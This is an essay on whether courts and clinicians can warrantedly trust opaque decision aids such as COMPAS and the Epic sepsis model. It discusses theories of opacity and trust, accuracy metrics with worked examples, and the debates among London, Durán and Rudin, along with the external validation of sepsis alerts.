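# Resting trust in opaque decision aids on tested results: courts and clinics

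## Opaque decision aids and what makes trust in them warranted

A decision aid is a statistical or machine-learning tool that gives a score, an alert or a recommendation to a person, who then makes the decision. Courts use such tools to estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again, and hospitals use them to spot patients whose condition is about to worsen. Many of these tools are opaque, meaning that the people who use them cannot follow how the tool got from the facts of the case to its output. Philosophers, computer scientists, doctors and judges disagree about whether those people may rely on the output anyway, on the ground that someone has checked the tool's outputs against what happened to real people.

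Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in a Wisconsin county court to attempting to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with an attachment from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool made by the company Northpointe. The attachment showed Loomis's risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending as three bars on a scale from one to ten, and all three were in the high range. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. Neither the judge nor Loomis could find out how the scores were calculated, because Northpointe treats the method as a trade secret. On appeal, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Justice Shirley Abrahamson of the Wisconsin Supreme Court wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works, and that "few answers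 were available".

The hospital case is more routine. Hundreds of US hospitals have installed the Epic Sepsis Model version 2, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. The model scores every patient from 0 to 100 every fifteen minutes, and an alert appears once the score passes a threshold chosen by the hospital (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026). A nurse who sees an alert for a patient who looks well can search the chart for signs of infection, but she cannot tell from the alert why it appeared.

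### Where the opacity comes from

The judge could not learn how the answers behind Loomis's scores were weighted because Northpointe would not disclose it. The nurse's hospital also runs a proprietary model, but disclosure alone would not help her much. The model is an ensemble of gradient-boosted trees. Each small decision tree is fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left, and the trees' outputs add up to the score. Epic, a records company, built the model with 66 features from 900 candidate variables. Even if Epic published every tree, an engineer could trace the arithmetic for one patient and still be unable to explain the result in medical terms. *Stop comparing spells* (2026), a defense of mechanistic reasoning in medicine, makes the same criticism of neural networks that predict sepsis, and adds that the clinician's decision may depend on the missing information. The model may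 have detected an early sign of decline, or it may be responding to an accidental pattern in its training data.

Secrecy and complexity often occur together, but a simple model can also be secret. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a study in two Houston emergency departments, notes that version 1 of Epic's model was a penalized logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. This is about as simple as statistical models get, but Epic kept it proprietary.

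A decision aid can also be opaque because its users lack expertise. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed 15 emergency physicians and rapid-response nurses at Duke University Hospital about Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning model built by Duke's own researchers. Both groups said they lacked the knowledge to assess whether the model was valid. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports similar findings from interviews with 20 clinicians at another hospital. None fully understood the sepsis model they worked with, and some wrongly believed that it checked whether measurements had crossed fixed thresholds.

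The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A company can disclose a secret and a hospital can train its staff, but neither helps much when a model is too large for anyone to survey. So anyone who proposes to rely on test results alone owes an extra argument when the only obstacle to an explanation is the vendor's refusal to give one.

The usual philosophical definition covers all of these situations. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person X at a given time if and only if X does not know "all of the epistemically relevant elements" of it at that time. These elements are roughly the steps that bear on whether the output is justified, and they vary with the case. For example, one mathematician needs to see a step in a proof that another finds trivial. Humphreys also calls a process *essentially*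 opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all those elements. COMPAS was opaque to the judge, but a court order or a change of company policy could have altered that. Humphreys had large scientific simulations in mind for the stronger notion, since no human can check every step of one, and big neural networks seem to fit it too. It is less clear whether a model with 66 features and many decision trees is essentially opaque.

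Because of the word "all", one missing element is enough to satisfy the weaker definition. Almost every tool is therefore opaque to almost everyone who uses it, and we learn little from the label alone. Usually a tool is only *partly* opaque to people. They know some facts about it, such as its inputs, purpose and test results, but not how it reaches a given output. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in their survey *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, borrow a division from the philosopher Kathleen Creel between three kinds of knowledge: how an algorithm works as a whole (functional transparency), how the code implements it (structural transparency), and how the program ran on a particular occasion with particular data (run transparency).

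Loomis had a little of this. According to Northpointe's published guide, the risk scores are based largely on criminal history, with limited use of matters such as substance abuse and criminal associates. His report also listed 21 questions with the answers recorded for him, including twelve earlier arrests. He could therefore have corrected a wrong arrest count, but he could not have worked out how much the correction should change his score.

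### Trust in a stated contract

If a full explanation of a tool's process is out of reach, trust in the tool has to rest on something else, and some of the alternatives are bad grounds for trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) gives the most useful account of the difference between good and bad grounds. It defines trusting a model as believing that the model can keep some contract and accepting vulnerability to what it does. A contract is any behavior, stated or implied, that the person expects of the model.

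Vulnerability means that something can go wrong for the person and that she knows it. The trial judge in Loomis's case later said that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. If so, the score made no difference to the sentence, and by this definition he never trusted it. Loomis was the one with something to lose, but he had no say in whether the court used the tool. The nurse fits the definition better. If she turns to other patients because no alert has appeared, she is depending on the model and will have to answer for the delay if it has missed a case.

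The contract matters just as much, because a model that fulfills one contract can fail to fulfill another. Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. The report given to the judge included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless asked the judge to use them in choosing the sentence. Good evidence that COMPAS identifies people who would benefit from a treatment program would not warrant trusting it for sentencing.

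Some philosophers would not call any of this trust. Durán and Pozzi describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor" such as goodwill or commitment, which is why a friend can betray us but a car that won't start can only disappoint us. Jacovi and colleagues keep the word because people do attribute intentions to AI systems. The distinction matters little to someone deciding whether to act on a score, since she needs good grounds for expecting the tool to do its job either way.

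Those grounds make trust *warranted*. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. Trust in the model is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, which can be tested by changing the model's ability to keep the contract and seeing whether the trust changes too. Suppose a user trusts a model because its interface looks polished. Good interfaces and good models tend to go together, since a large budget pays for both, but the interface does not make the predictions accurate. If someone wrecked the model behind the interface, the user would trust it as before, so her trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

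The definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure how much people trust the model, then handicap it, improve it or replace it with an oracle that is always right, and measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. The definition doesn't specify how quickly trust has to respond. A nurse who relies on last year's validation study would have trusted the model less if the study had gone badly, so in that sense the model's ability did cause her trust. But if the model deteriorates this month, her trust won't change until somebody tests it again.

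### Trust from reasoning and trust from results

Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, note evidence that clinicians' trust depends on how understandable and how accurate a tool seems to them. Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust on either basis can be warranted. *Intrinsic* trust comes from the model's reasoning. The user must understand the model's true decision process, and that process must match her prior idea of good reasoning, as when a doctor backs a claim with respectable studies. A layperson can easily read a small decision tree, but it gives her no intrinsic trust on an expert matter because she doesn't know what good reasoning about that matter looks like.

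Partial knowledge can also produce intrinsic distrust. One Duke physician told Sandhu and colleagues that the Sepsis Watch team reliably called about a patient an hour after a doctor ordered blood cultures. If the physician had read the pattern correctly, the model's output partly reflected the doctor's own suspicion.

*Extrinsic* trust comes from the model's behavior, as with a doctor who has a long record of correct diagnoses. Jacovi and colleagues list three sources for it: the opinion of an expert who has examined the model, its performance in actual use, and its performance on test sets. The clinicians who spoke to Henry and colleagues drew on all three. They had watched the system work, their own colleagues had endorsed it, and they valued studies of it. They did not think understanding its logic in an individual case would change their decisions. Computational reliabilism, which Durán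 (2025) upholds in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, turns this attitude into the general principle that a reliable algorithm justifies belief in its output whether or not anyone understands how it works.

Jacovi and colleagues describe extrinsic trust as trust in the evaluation scheme. A good result supports trust in a model only if a bad model could not have obtained it, and they name three assumptions that this requires.

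The data must represent the cases in which people will use the tool, and the recorded outcomes must be correct. In Loomis's case, the defense expert testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged that the state had not yet completed a validation study on its own population. An emergency physician told Henry and colleagues that the question to ask is whether the validation group "looks like the patients that I'm treating".

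Test results also support trust in a tool only while conditions stay roughly as they were when the testers collected the data. Populations, policing and medical practice all change. The Wisconsin court therefore warned that risk tools need constant monitoring and re-norming (recalculating the scores against an up-to-date comparison group).

Finally, the metric must match the contract, so that a model passes if and only if it can do the job. It is easy to choose the wrong metric without noticing, because the common ones sound alike but measure different things.

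### The basic measures of accuracy

In an invented group of 1,000 patients, 50 go on to develop sepsis. A model gives each patient one of four predicted risks, and the hospital sets the alert to appear at 20% or above.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Developed sepsis | Did not | Observed rate | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700 | 7 | 693 | 1% | No |
| 5% | 160 | 8 | 152 | 5% | No |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% | Yes |
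| 60% | 40 | 15 | 25 | 37.5% | Yes |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 5% | 140 alerts |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, in this case 35 of 50, or 70%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag, 845 of 950, or about 89%. A nurse looking at an alert wants to know the *positive predictive value*, which is the share of flagged patients who develop sepsis. Here it is 35 of 140, or 25%, so three in four alerts are false despite the much higher sensitivity and specificity.

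The positive predictive value also depends heavily on how common the condition is. Move the same model to a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, hold sensitivity and specificity fixed, and it will flag 7 of them along with about 109 others. The value drops to 6%. (For the real Epic alert, in hospitals where sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays, Tuttle and colleagues put it at 14.5%.)

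Personal experience is a poor guide to these quantities. A nurse who follows up alerts will get some sense of the positive predictive value but much less of the sensitivity, because nothing on her screen identified the 15 patients the model missed.

The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without. The patient with sepsis scores higher in 36,319 pairs and ties in 8,042, so the AUROC is (36,319 + 4,021) / 47,500, or about 0.85.

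*Calibration* is agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. The model is well calibrated in the first three rows but badly calibrated in the last, where it predicts 24 cases among 40 patients and 15 occur. This error does not affect the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores and would still be 0.85 if the bottom group's predicted risk were changed to 37.5% or 99%. The error is tolerable if a hospital only wants to rank patients for attention, but not if a doctor is weighing a risky treatment against a stated 60% chance of sepsis.

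Calibration only makes sense for a number that is meant to be a probability. Epic's score runs from 0 to 100 and looks like a percentage, but Tuttle and colleagues note that it is not an absolute probability, so a score of 60 does not mean that 60 in 100 such patients will develop sepsis. The bars in Loomis's report can be misread in the same way. A score of eight out of ten is not an 80% chance of reoffending, and the Wisconsin court observed that COMPAS compares a defendant with a group and does not predict the specific likelihood that he will offend again.

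## The case for relying on tested results without an explanation, and the objections

Suppose a hospital's sepsis model does well on all of these measures, but nobody can explain why it issued an alert for one particular patient. The best-known argument for acting on the alert anyway comes from the philosopher Alex John London, who proposed in a 2019 essay that doctors treat opaque models the way they already treat drugs that nobody fully understands. Ratti and Zuchowski's *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?* calls the essay influential.

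### London's argument from medicine

London thinks we are wrong to expect experts to explain their advice, although some can. A structural engineer knows what loads a bridge must carry and how its materials behave, so she can show a client why one design will stand and a cheaper one won't. Doctors often can't give such explanations, because medical knowledge of causes is patchy. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach phase III (the large, late trials) fail there, although researchers had some reason to expect each of them to work.

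Doctors also get good results from treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilize mood for more than half a century and still aren't sure why it works.

Doctors have made serious mistakes by relying on plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to milder operations because a theory of breast cancer implied that removing as much tissue as possible would make the disease less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Oncologists made a similar mistake with high-dose chemotherapy and bone marrow transplants for late-stage breast cancer. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer. But in one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A got more cancer and died at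 a higher rate, and the investigators stopped the trial early.

London adds that doctors are fairly opaque themselves. Patients in a clinic often differ from the patients in trials, so a doctor adjusts for age, other illnesses and much else, using associations she may not be able to put into words. An equally qualified colleague might adjust differently. We can at least measure how often a model is wrong.

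He concludes that where causal knowledge is incomplete, the justification for relying on a tool has to come from empirical testing. Refusing an accurate tool because it is opaque can lead to missed diagnoses and needless tests. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" when there is no assurance that patients gain something in return for the lost accuracy.

The conclusion comes with conditions. Developers should name the tasks for which they have validated a model, as a drug's label lists what the drug treats, and regulators should confine the model to those tasks. Testers should try it on several datasets, compare it with ordinary care in prospective trials, and keep auditing it as practice changes. One well-known model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk, and London takes even this case as a lesson in limiting a model to the question its data can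 answer.

Some of these premises support the conclusion less than they seem to. Radical mastectomy shows that a theory needs to be tested in trials, but not that trials are enough on their own. Knowledge of mechanisms can still help a doctor judge whether a trial's result applies to a patient unlike those in the trial. Ratti and Zuchowski mention scholars of medicine who want evidence from both trials and mechanisms for this sort of reason. The comparison with doctors is also somewhat weak, because a colleague can ask a doctor whether she took the patient's kidney disease into account. London would reply that people rationalize their decisions afterwards. That is true, but the question may still expose an oversight.

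This argument applies partly to courts. Its first premise holds there, because nobody has a good causal theory of reoffending either. But a drug trial works because investigators can agree on what counts as getting better. A court can check a prediction of rearrest against later arrests, whereas no later event shows that a sentence was the right one.

### Durán's definition of a justified belief

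Computational reliabilism is more general than London's argument, which rests on the practice of one profession. It builds on process reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The theory implies that people are justified in believing what they see even if they know nothing about the retina. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) applied the idea to computer simulations, and *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extended it to machine learning.

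By his definition, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. A reliable system gives true outputs most of the time, with "true" used loosely to mean something close to "adequate for the purpose at hand". It must tend to do so over an appropriate range of cases, so a good record due to luck isn't enough. For a system to be reliable, people must have specified, coded, implemented and maintained it in accordance with a range of "reliability indicators".

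Durán sorts the indicators into three types and illustrates what each contributes with his main example. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used a system called BenevolentAI to search for existing drugs that might help, and it identified baricitinib, a rheumatoid arthritis treatment.

*Technical performance* covers validation, error rates, data handling and the past record of the methods used. BenevolentAI, for example, relied on a search technique that had worked well on similar problems. Past failures also count. The inadequately tested software of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients overdoses, and its cryptic error messages left the operators unable to respond properly.

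*Scientific practice* concerns the knowledge built into the system. BenevolentAI drew on known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs, and experts in those fields contributed to the work. In *social assessment*, the wider community examines the outputs through debate, replication and further experiments. Other scientists objected that baricitinib could suppress interferon, part of the body's defense against viruses, and so endanger patients with weak immune systems. The drug's proponents largely accepted the point, and later laboratory work supported their belief in the drug.

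Computational reliabilism does not require anyone to follow the program's steps, but it does require a good deal of knowledge about the program, its makers and its field. A high score on a test set is not enough. However, Durán says that no indicator guarantees reliability everywhere, and he does not rank or weight them, so two hospitals could accept his definition, examine the same sepsis model and come to different conclusions.

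In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply the view to medicine and hold that reliable results are necessary but not sufficient to justify a physician's action. A physician may be justified in believing that a mole is malignant and still have to work out with the patient what treatment is worth having.

### The classifier of "criminal" faces

Durán tests his view on a case in which the numbers look excellent and the conclusion is absurd. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang used more than 1,850 ID photos to build a neural network that sorted faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". About 1,120 of the photos showed people without convictions. The rest showed people who had convictions or were wanted by the police.

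The network's AUROC was 0.954, so it would score a random "criminal" photo above a random "non-criminal" one about 95% of the time. (Durán takes the figure to mean that it classified about 95% of the faces correctly, but an AUROC can't tell us that, since the share of correct classifications depends on the threshold.)

To check this result, Wu and Zhang tried to rule out effects of lighting, camera angle and clothing. They also assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, and its average accuracy fell to 48%, about as good as tossing a coin. So the original network had probably found some difference between the two sets of photos, not just memorized them. But the random-label test can't show what the difference was, and it would give the same result if the sets differed only in how they were collected. Wu and Zhang nevertheless announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

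Durán denies that the network's output justified believing that anyone was a criminal. He points out that developers can manufacture high accuracy by choosing the data and tuning the settings. A model can also predict well while being wrong about its subject, as Ptolemy's astronomy was. Defending the outputs by pointing to the functions inside the network that produced them would be circular.

Durán's main complaint is that the network had no connection to anything people know about crime. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws, social conditions and how people interpret both, but the network used only facial measurements and two labels. It did well on some technical indicators but met none for scientific practice, and no scientific debate had vindicated its findings. Durán calls this sort of work "just a bunch of data analysis". He allows that it can still justify belief if the relevant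 community later tests the outputs and fits them into what it knows.

A reliabilist may not be entitled to this verdict. If the network kept separating convicted from unconvicted people in new photos from many places, its outputs would be true most of the time, and a theory of crime would not make them true more often. Durán's best answer is that the network's output was "criminal", not "resembles the convicted people in this collection", and that Wu and Zhang never tested the first claim. That seems right, but it is an objection to the test, and Jacovi and colleagues already cover it by requiring representative data and correctly recorded outcomes.

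Even with perfect labels, base rates would have been a problem. Around two in five of the photos showed "criminals". Suppose the network had a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% and scanned a crowd of 1,000 people, 10 of them with convictions. It would flag 9 of the 10 and 99 people without convictions, so about 92% of the people it flagged would have no conviction.

London and Durán seem to disagree about what theory is for. London accepts a model that has learned only associations, while Durán wants links to established knowledge. Ratti and Zuchowski offer a way to reconcile these views, arguing that a model may learn without any theory while its purpose can still fit or clash with what the field knows. An opaque network that looks for tumors has a sensible purpose, since tumors show up on scans. Criminology gives no reason to take the purpose of Wu and Zhang's network seriously, and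 one can see this without examining how the model works.

### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys, whose definition of opacity set off much of this debate, doubts that a rate of true outputs is enough to justify trust in an algorithm. In a 2020 talk he argued that one sufficiently serious error can undermine the case for treating an algorithm as a source of knowledge, even if the error is too rare to affect its success rate.

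Durán illustrates the worry with a face recognition system that has an excellent record of identifying suspects and then places an innocent person at the scene of a crime. If investigators also have DNA, they may catch the mistake. The danger is greater when they have no DNA and the algorithm's output is treated as evidence in its own right.

The Ariane 5 rocket's guidance software included modules that had worked properly on the earlier Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the flight, the software tried to store the rocket's horizontal velocity in a 16-bit integer, which was too small to hold it, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. In a simple count of outcomes, this was one failure after many successes.

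Durán replies with four conditions. He first separates random errors from systematic ones by running the algorithm again in similar circumstances. If the serious error doesn't recur, the user had bad luck and can go on regarding the algorithm as reliable. This won't help much with decision aids, because a fixed model normally returns the same score for the same chart, so nearly all of its errors will count as systematic.

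The other conditions deal with systematic errors. When circumstances change, as they did for face recognition when people started wearing masks in the pandemic, users should suspend their trust until the old circumstances return or someone adapts the algorithm. When evidence shows that an indicator was the wrong one, users must stop relying on that indicator. Durán would apply this last condition to anyone who still judged Wu and Zhang's network by its measurements of mouths and noses.

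Sometimes nobody has thought of the indicator that matters. NarxCare, a system that uses prescription records to look for drug misuse, wrongly flagged a patient named Kathryn as someone who shops around for drugs because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. Durán proposes letting scrutiny by the relevant community override the other indicators in critical cases, so that a physician who sees such a flag checks the patient's history before acting on it. He admits that this is a partial return to human judgment, and that his four conditions probably don't cover every case.

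They also come rather late, since somebody usually has to suffer the error before anyone can diagnose it. Ordinary validation is weak at ruling out rare serious errors beforehand. If such errors occur at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent test cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So 3,000 test cases without a serious error are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of one in 1,000. At that rate, a tool that scores 100,000 people a year could make about a hundred serious errors in that time.

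Durán's better reply is that Humphreys asks for more than any theory can provide. Errors are inevitable, and even a fully explainable tool will make some serious ones, as doctors and judges do. It is more useful to compare the serious errors people make with the tool to those they make without it. A single success rate doesn't allow this comparison, so Humphreys is right on that point.

### Reliable over which cases?

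"True most of the time" also leaves open which cases to count. Alcorn and colleagues showed a network pictures of vehicles in unusual positions, and it got 97% of the poses wrong, though it had recognized the ordinary views perfectly. Whether that network is reliable depends on whether we count cases like overturned school buses.

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman argues that, when judging a tool's reliability, we should count only cases that resemble the present one, both in the input and in what the user comes to believe. If a tool reports a tumor, the relevant cases are similar scans on which it reports a tumor and similar scans on which it should have reported one but didn't. Durán cites Buijsman but treats the choice of cases as a question of method, separate from his own question of when belief is justified.

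In the invented group of 1,000 patients from the previous section, the alert was right for 88%: the 35 it correctly flagged and the 845 it correctly left alone. Read literally, Durán's definition counts this alert as reliable, so a nurse who sees one is justified in believing that the patient will develop sepsis, even though only 25% of flagged patients do. An alert therefore gives her poor grounds for that belief, while the absence of one gives her good grounds for believing that the patient will stay free of sepsis, as 98% of unflagged patients do. A useless device that never raised an alert would be right for 95% of the patients, compared with the model's 88%.

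Interpreting the output carefully solves part of the problem. An alert with a positive predictive value of 25% justifies the belief that the patient's risk of sepsis is about five times the average, which is reason enough to examine her. It doesn't justify the belief that she will develop sepsis. The harder part is deciding which patients to count when measuring the model's accuracy. If we count every patient, the average may hide a group for whom the model works badly. If we count only patients very much like this one, we soon run out of test cases. Buijsman wants a range that is reasonably large but not too large, and he has no formula for finding it.

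### The inside of the tool, the user and the stakes

Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, questions whether we can judge a tool's reliability while ignoring its internal features as thoroughly as the theory suggests. He also asks how the indicators of reliability give warrant to the tool's output, and how to handle opacity about errors.

The first of these points identifies a real gap, because Durán says that the indicators confer reliability but declines to discuss how. He offers the microscope as a parallel, since we trust it because of the laws of optics, the skill of observers and a community that can accept or reject what they see. But the laws of optics describe how a microscope forms its image, so the comparison lends some support to Alvarado's second point, that internal features are indispensable.

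Durán himself quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who complains that when a deep learning system fails, nobody can tell whether the problem is the program, the method or a change in the environment. A hospital using such a system may know how often it fails but have little idea which patients it will be wrong about next month. Durán's general response is that justification is always provisional and that the indicators can improve.

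Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept much of the theory but think it focuses on the wrong process. The belief belongs to a person, so the process that produces it includes whatever she does with the output. They describe a rescue robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may conclude that it is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output is therefore part of an unreliable process in the first case and a reliable one in the second.

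Their robot also draws a radiation map, which at present shows radiation only from solid objects. A police officer who doesn't know this could walk into a contaminated laboratory that looks clean on the map. Durán has since written that the relevant process includes both the algorithm and the setting in which people use it. Schmidt and Blatt note this but object that he doesn't work out the consequences. One is that testing a sepsis model alone can't establish that nurses who use it form reliable beliefs.

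Schmidt and Blatt's other main point is that the required rate of true beliefs depends on what is at stake. In a standard example they borrow from epistemology, you drive past your bank on a Friday, see a long line and decide to come back on Saturday, because you remember that the bank opens then. If a late deposit would lead to a small fine, most people would say that you know the bank will be open. If it would be disastrous, they are inclined to say that you don't know and ought to check, although your evidence is the same. Philosophers disagree about whether stakes affect knowledge in this way. But even those who think they don't will want more evidence before relying on a decision aid for a decision that could ruin a life.

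Schmidt and Blatt say, though, that assessors may have to treat false positives and false negatives separately, so higher stakes do not simply call for higher accuracy across the board. A missed case of sepsis can kill, while a false alert takes up a few minutes of a nurse's time, so a hospital may sensibly accept many false alerts. False positives are harder to accept when they can contribute to a longer prison sentence.

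Most users can't carry out an assessment like this themselves. Schmidt and Blatt would give the job to certifiers, independent institutions that check a system against recognized standards and also check its users' training. Certifiers would need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, which lists the system's main elements, the design choices behind it, the problems its developers foresee and the measures they have taken. This requirement brings back some of the transparency that computational reliabilism was meant to do without. But a construction model is still much less than a full explanation of each output, and a company could give it to a certifier without publishing it. Northpointe's refusal to disclose how COMPAS weighs its inputs therefore looks harder to defend, because an outside expert could have examined the method in confidence.

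### Where a model differs from a drug

Ratti and Zuchowski ask what kind of analogy London draws with drugs. In one kind, people use known similarities between things to predict a further one. Thomas Reid, for example, reasoned in the eighteenth century that the other planets may well have living creatures because they resemble the Earth in several other ways.

London's argument can be read in the same way. On this reading, drug knowledge and machine learning both rest on associations, use little theory, and are opaque. Randomized trials work for drugs despite these features, the argument goes, so they should work for models too.

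Ratti and Zuchowski reply that the inference fails even for drugs. Experience has shown that drug trials work despite our knowledge of drugs being associative, untheoretical and opaque, not because of it. So the fact that models share these three features doesn't imply that the same trials will work for them. At most, it makes it reasonable to try something similar.

They think the analogy is worth keeping as a source of ideas, and they take the most useful one from earlier work by London and Jonathan Kimmelman on how drugs reach the clinic. A molecule becomes a treatment only when it comes with information about the dose, the timing, the patients who should and shouldn't get it, and the outcome to expect. Drug development is largely a search for this information and for the limits beyond which the drug stops being useful. A doctor can then compare her patient with what was found.

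A model needs a package of its own, and its contents are different:

| Part of the package | For a drug | For a model |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions of use | Dose, schedule, other treatments, eligible patients | Training data, intended users, hardware and software |
| Evidence of success | Clinical outcomes and how long to follow them | Performance measures, and the reasons for choosing them |
| Function | The condition it treats | The decision it serves, and whether it informs that decision or drives it |

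The differences in the middle and right-hand columns matter in practice. A drug's molecule stays the same when a hospital buys new equipment, but a model trained on one vendor's processed images may fail on another's. A model trained to recognize COVID-19 by its early symptoms may become less accurate as the virus mutates. Some developers also keep retraining their models, so the tool in use is no longer quite the one somebody tested. Models can also rely on shortcuts, such as a mark on a scan that has nothing to do with the disease but happened to accompany it in the training data.

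Ratti and Zuchowski don't claim that their list is complete, and they say little about how much each item adds to reliability. But they do show that the claim "it passed a trial, like a drug" is incomplete until one adds with which data, for which users and for what decision.

### When the opacity is avoidable

The arguments so far rest on the assumption that people must choose between an opaque tool and a worse one. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin challenged this assumption in a 2019 article. She argued that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models that people can understand, rather than try to explain black boxes. According to Durán and Jongsma, she wants to exclude black boxes from sensitive fields such as medicine.

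Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy always requires complexity. When the inputs are meaningful quantities such as ages and arrest counts, she says, simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones. One of her examples is a short set of rules that predicts a new arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, or has more than three priors. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County in Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant could check them in a minute, and could see that they count his age and sex against him and challenge that.

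Durán and Jongsma argue that the call for transparency leads to a regress. If a second algorithm shows how the black box reached its result, we need a reason to believe the second algorithm, and if it is opaque too, we have only moved the problem. This is a fair criticism of post hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to Rudin's proposal. Her three rules are the model itself, so there is no second algorithm to doubt.

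London has two better replies. First, a model from a simple family isn't always interpretable, since nobody can hold a linear formula with hundreds of terms in mind. Second, people who can read a model may read too much into it. He mentions a model that associated a *negative* cocaine test with a higher chance of readmission to hospital. The association doesn't show what causes readmission or how to prevent it. Someone who mistook it for a cause could do harm, and would be more likely to make that mistake because the model is readable.

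His charge of lethal prejudice, however, depends on the opaque model being more accurate. Where a readable model does equally well, preferring it does patients no harm. Where there is a gap, the number of patients affected matters more than the difference in AUROC. Suppose that a readable model, with the same number of alerts, caught 34 of the 50 sepsis cases in our invented group where the opaque one caught 35. Choosing the readable model would mean one more missed patient per 1,000, and the hospital would have to ask whether staff who understood the model would catch at least that many of its mistakes, which they might not. The gap is also likely to vary by task. Simple models have more difficulty with medical images than with arrest records, because a single pixel means nothing by itself.

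In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Joshua Hatherley, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argue that London's charge of lethal prejudice could apply instead to a preference for the more accurate black box. Patients benefit from a model only through what they and their doctors do with its outputs, so they don't gain from a black box's extra accuracy if doctors won't use it or misunderstand its outputs. Schmidt and Blatt make the same point about the robot's operator, and in both cases it is an empirical claim. Some clinicians may do just as well without an explanation, like those who told Henry and colleagues that explanations of individual alerts wouldn't change their decisions.

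Rudin also proposed, more mildly, that anyone who introduces a black box should have to report how accurately interpretable methods perform the same task. London could accept this without giving up any of his premises, because without that comparison nobody can tell whether preferring the simpler model is a prejudice.

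## Testing accuracy on new cases: the sepsis alert

London, Durán and Rudin disagree about explanations, but all three need to know how accurate a model is on patients whose records its developers never used. Developers usually test a model on some of their own records that they held back from training. This can expose a model that has merely memorized its training cases, but it gives little idea of how the model will do in another hospital, where patients may be sicker or the laboratory slower. *External validation* means testing the model on data from people, places or periods not used to build it.

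Accuracy can drop steeply at a new site. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, took a neural network trained on US intensive care records and ran it on 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin. Its AUROC was 0.84 on held-back US patients and 0.67 in Berlin. With the threshold set to catch 80% of cases, a patient without sepsis set off a false alarm about every four hours in the US data and more than once every two hours in Berlin.

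### How researchers run the test

Before scoring any patients, researchers should decide what the alert is for. If it prompts a nurse to examine a patient immediately, it has to accurately predict sepsis in the next few hours, but if it only adds the patient to a watchlist, the sepsis it predicts can occur at any time during the rest of the stay.

Anyone reporting a model's accuracy also has to say which patients were included. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model on 198,494 encounters (hospital stays and emergency visits) in the Mass General Brigham system and got an AUROC of 0.89. But 68% of these encounters ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Including them raises the AUROC because a model can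 easily rank a septic patient above someone who was never likely to be ill. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75.

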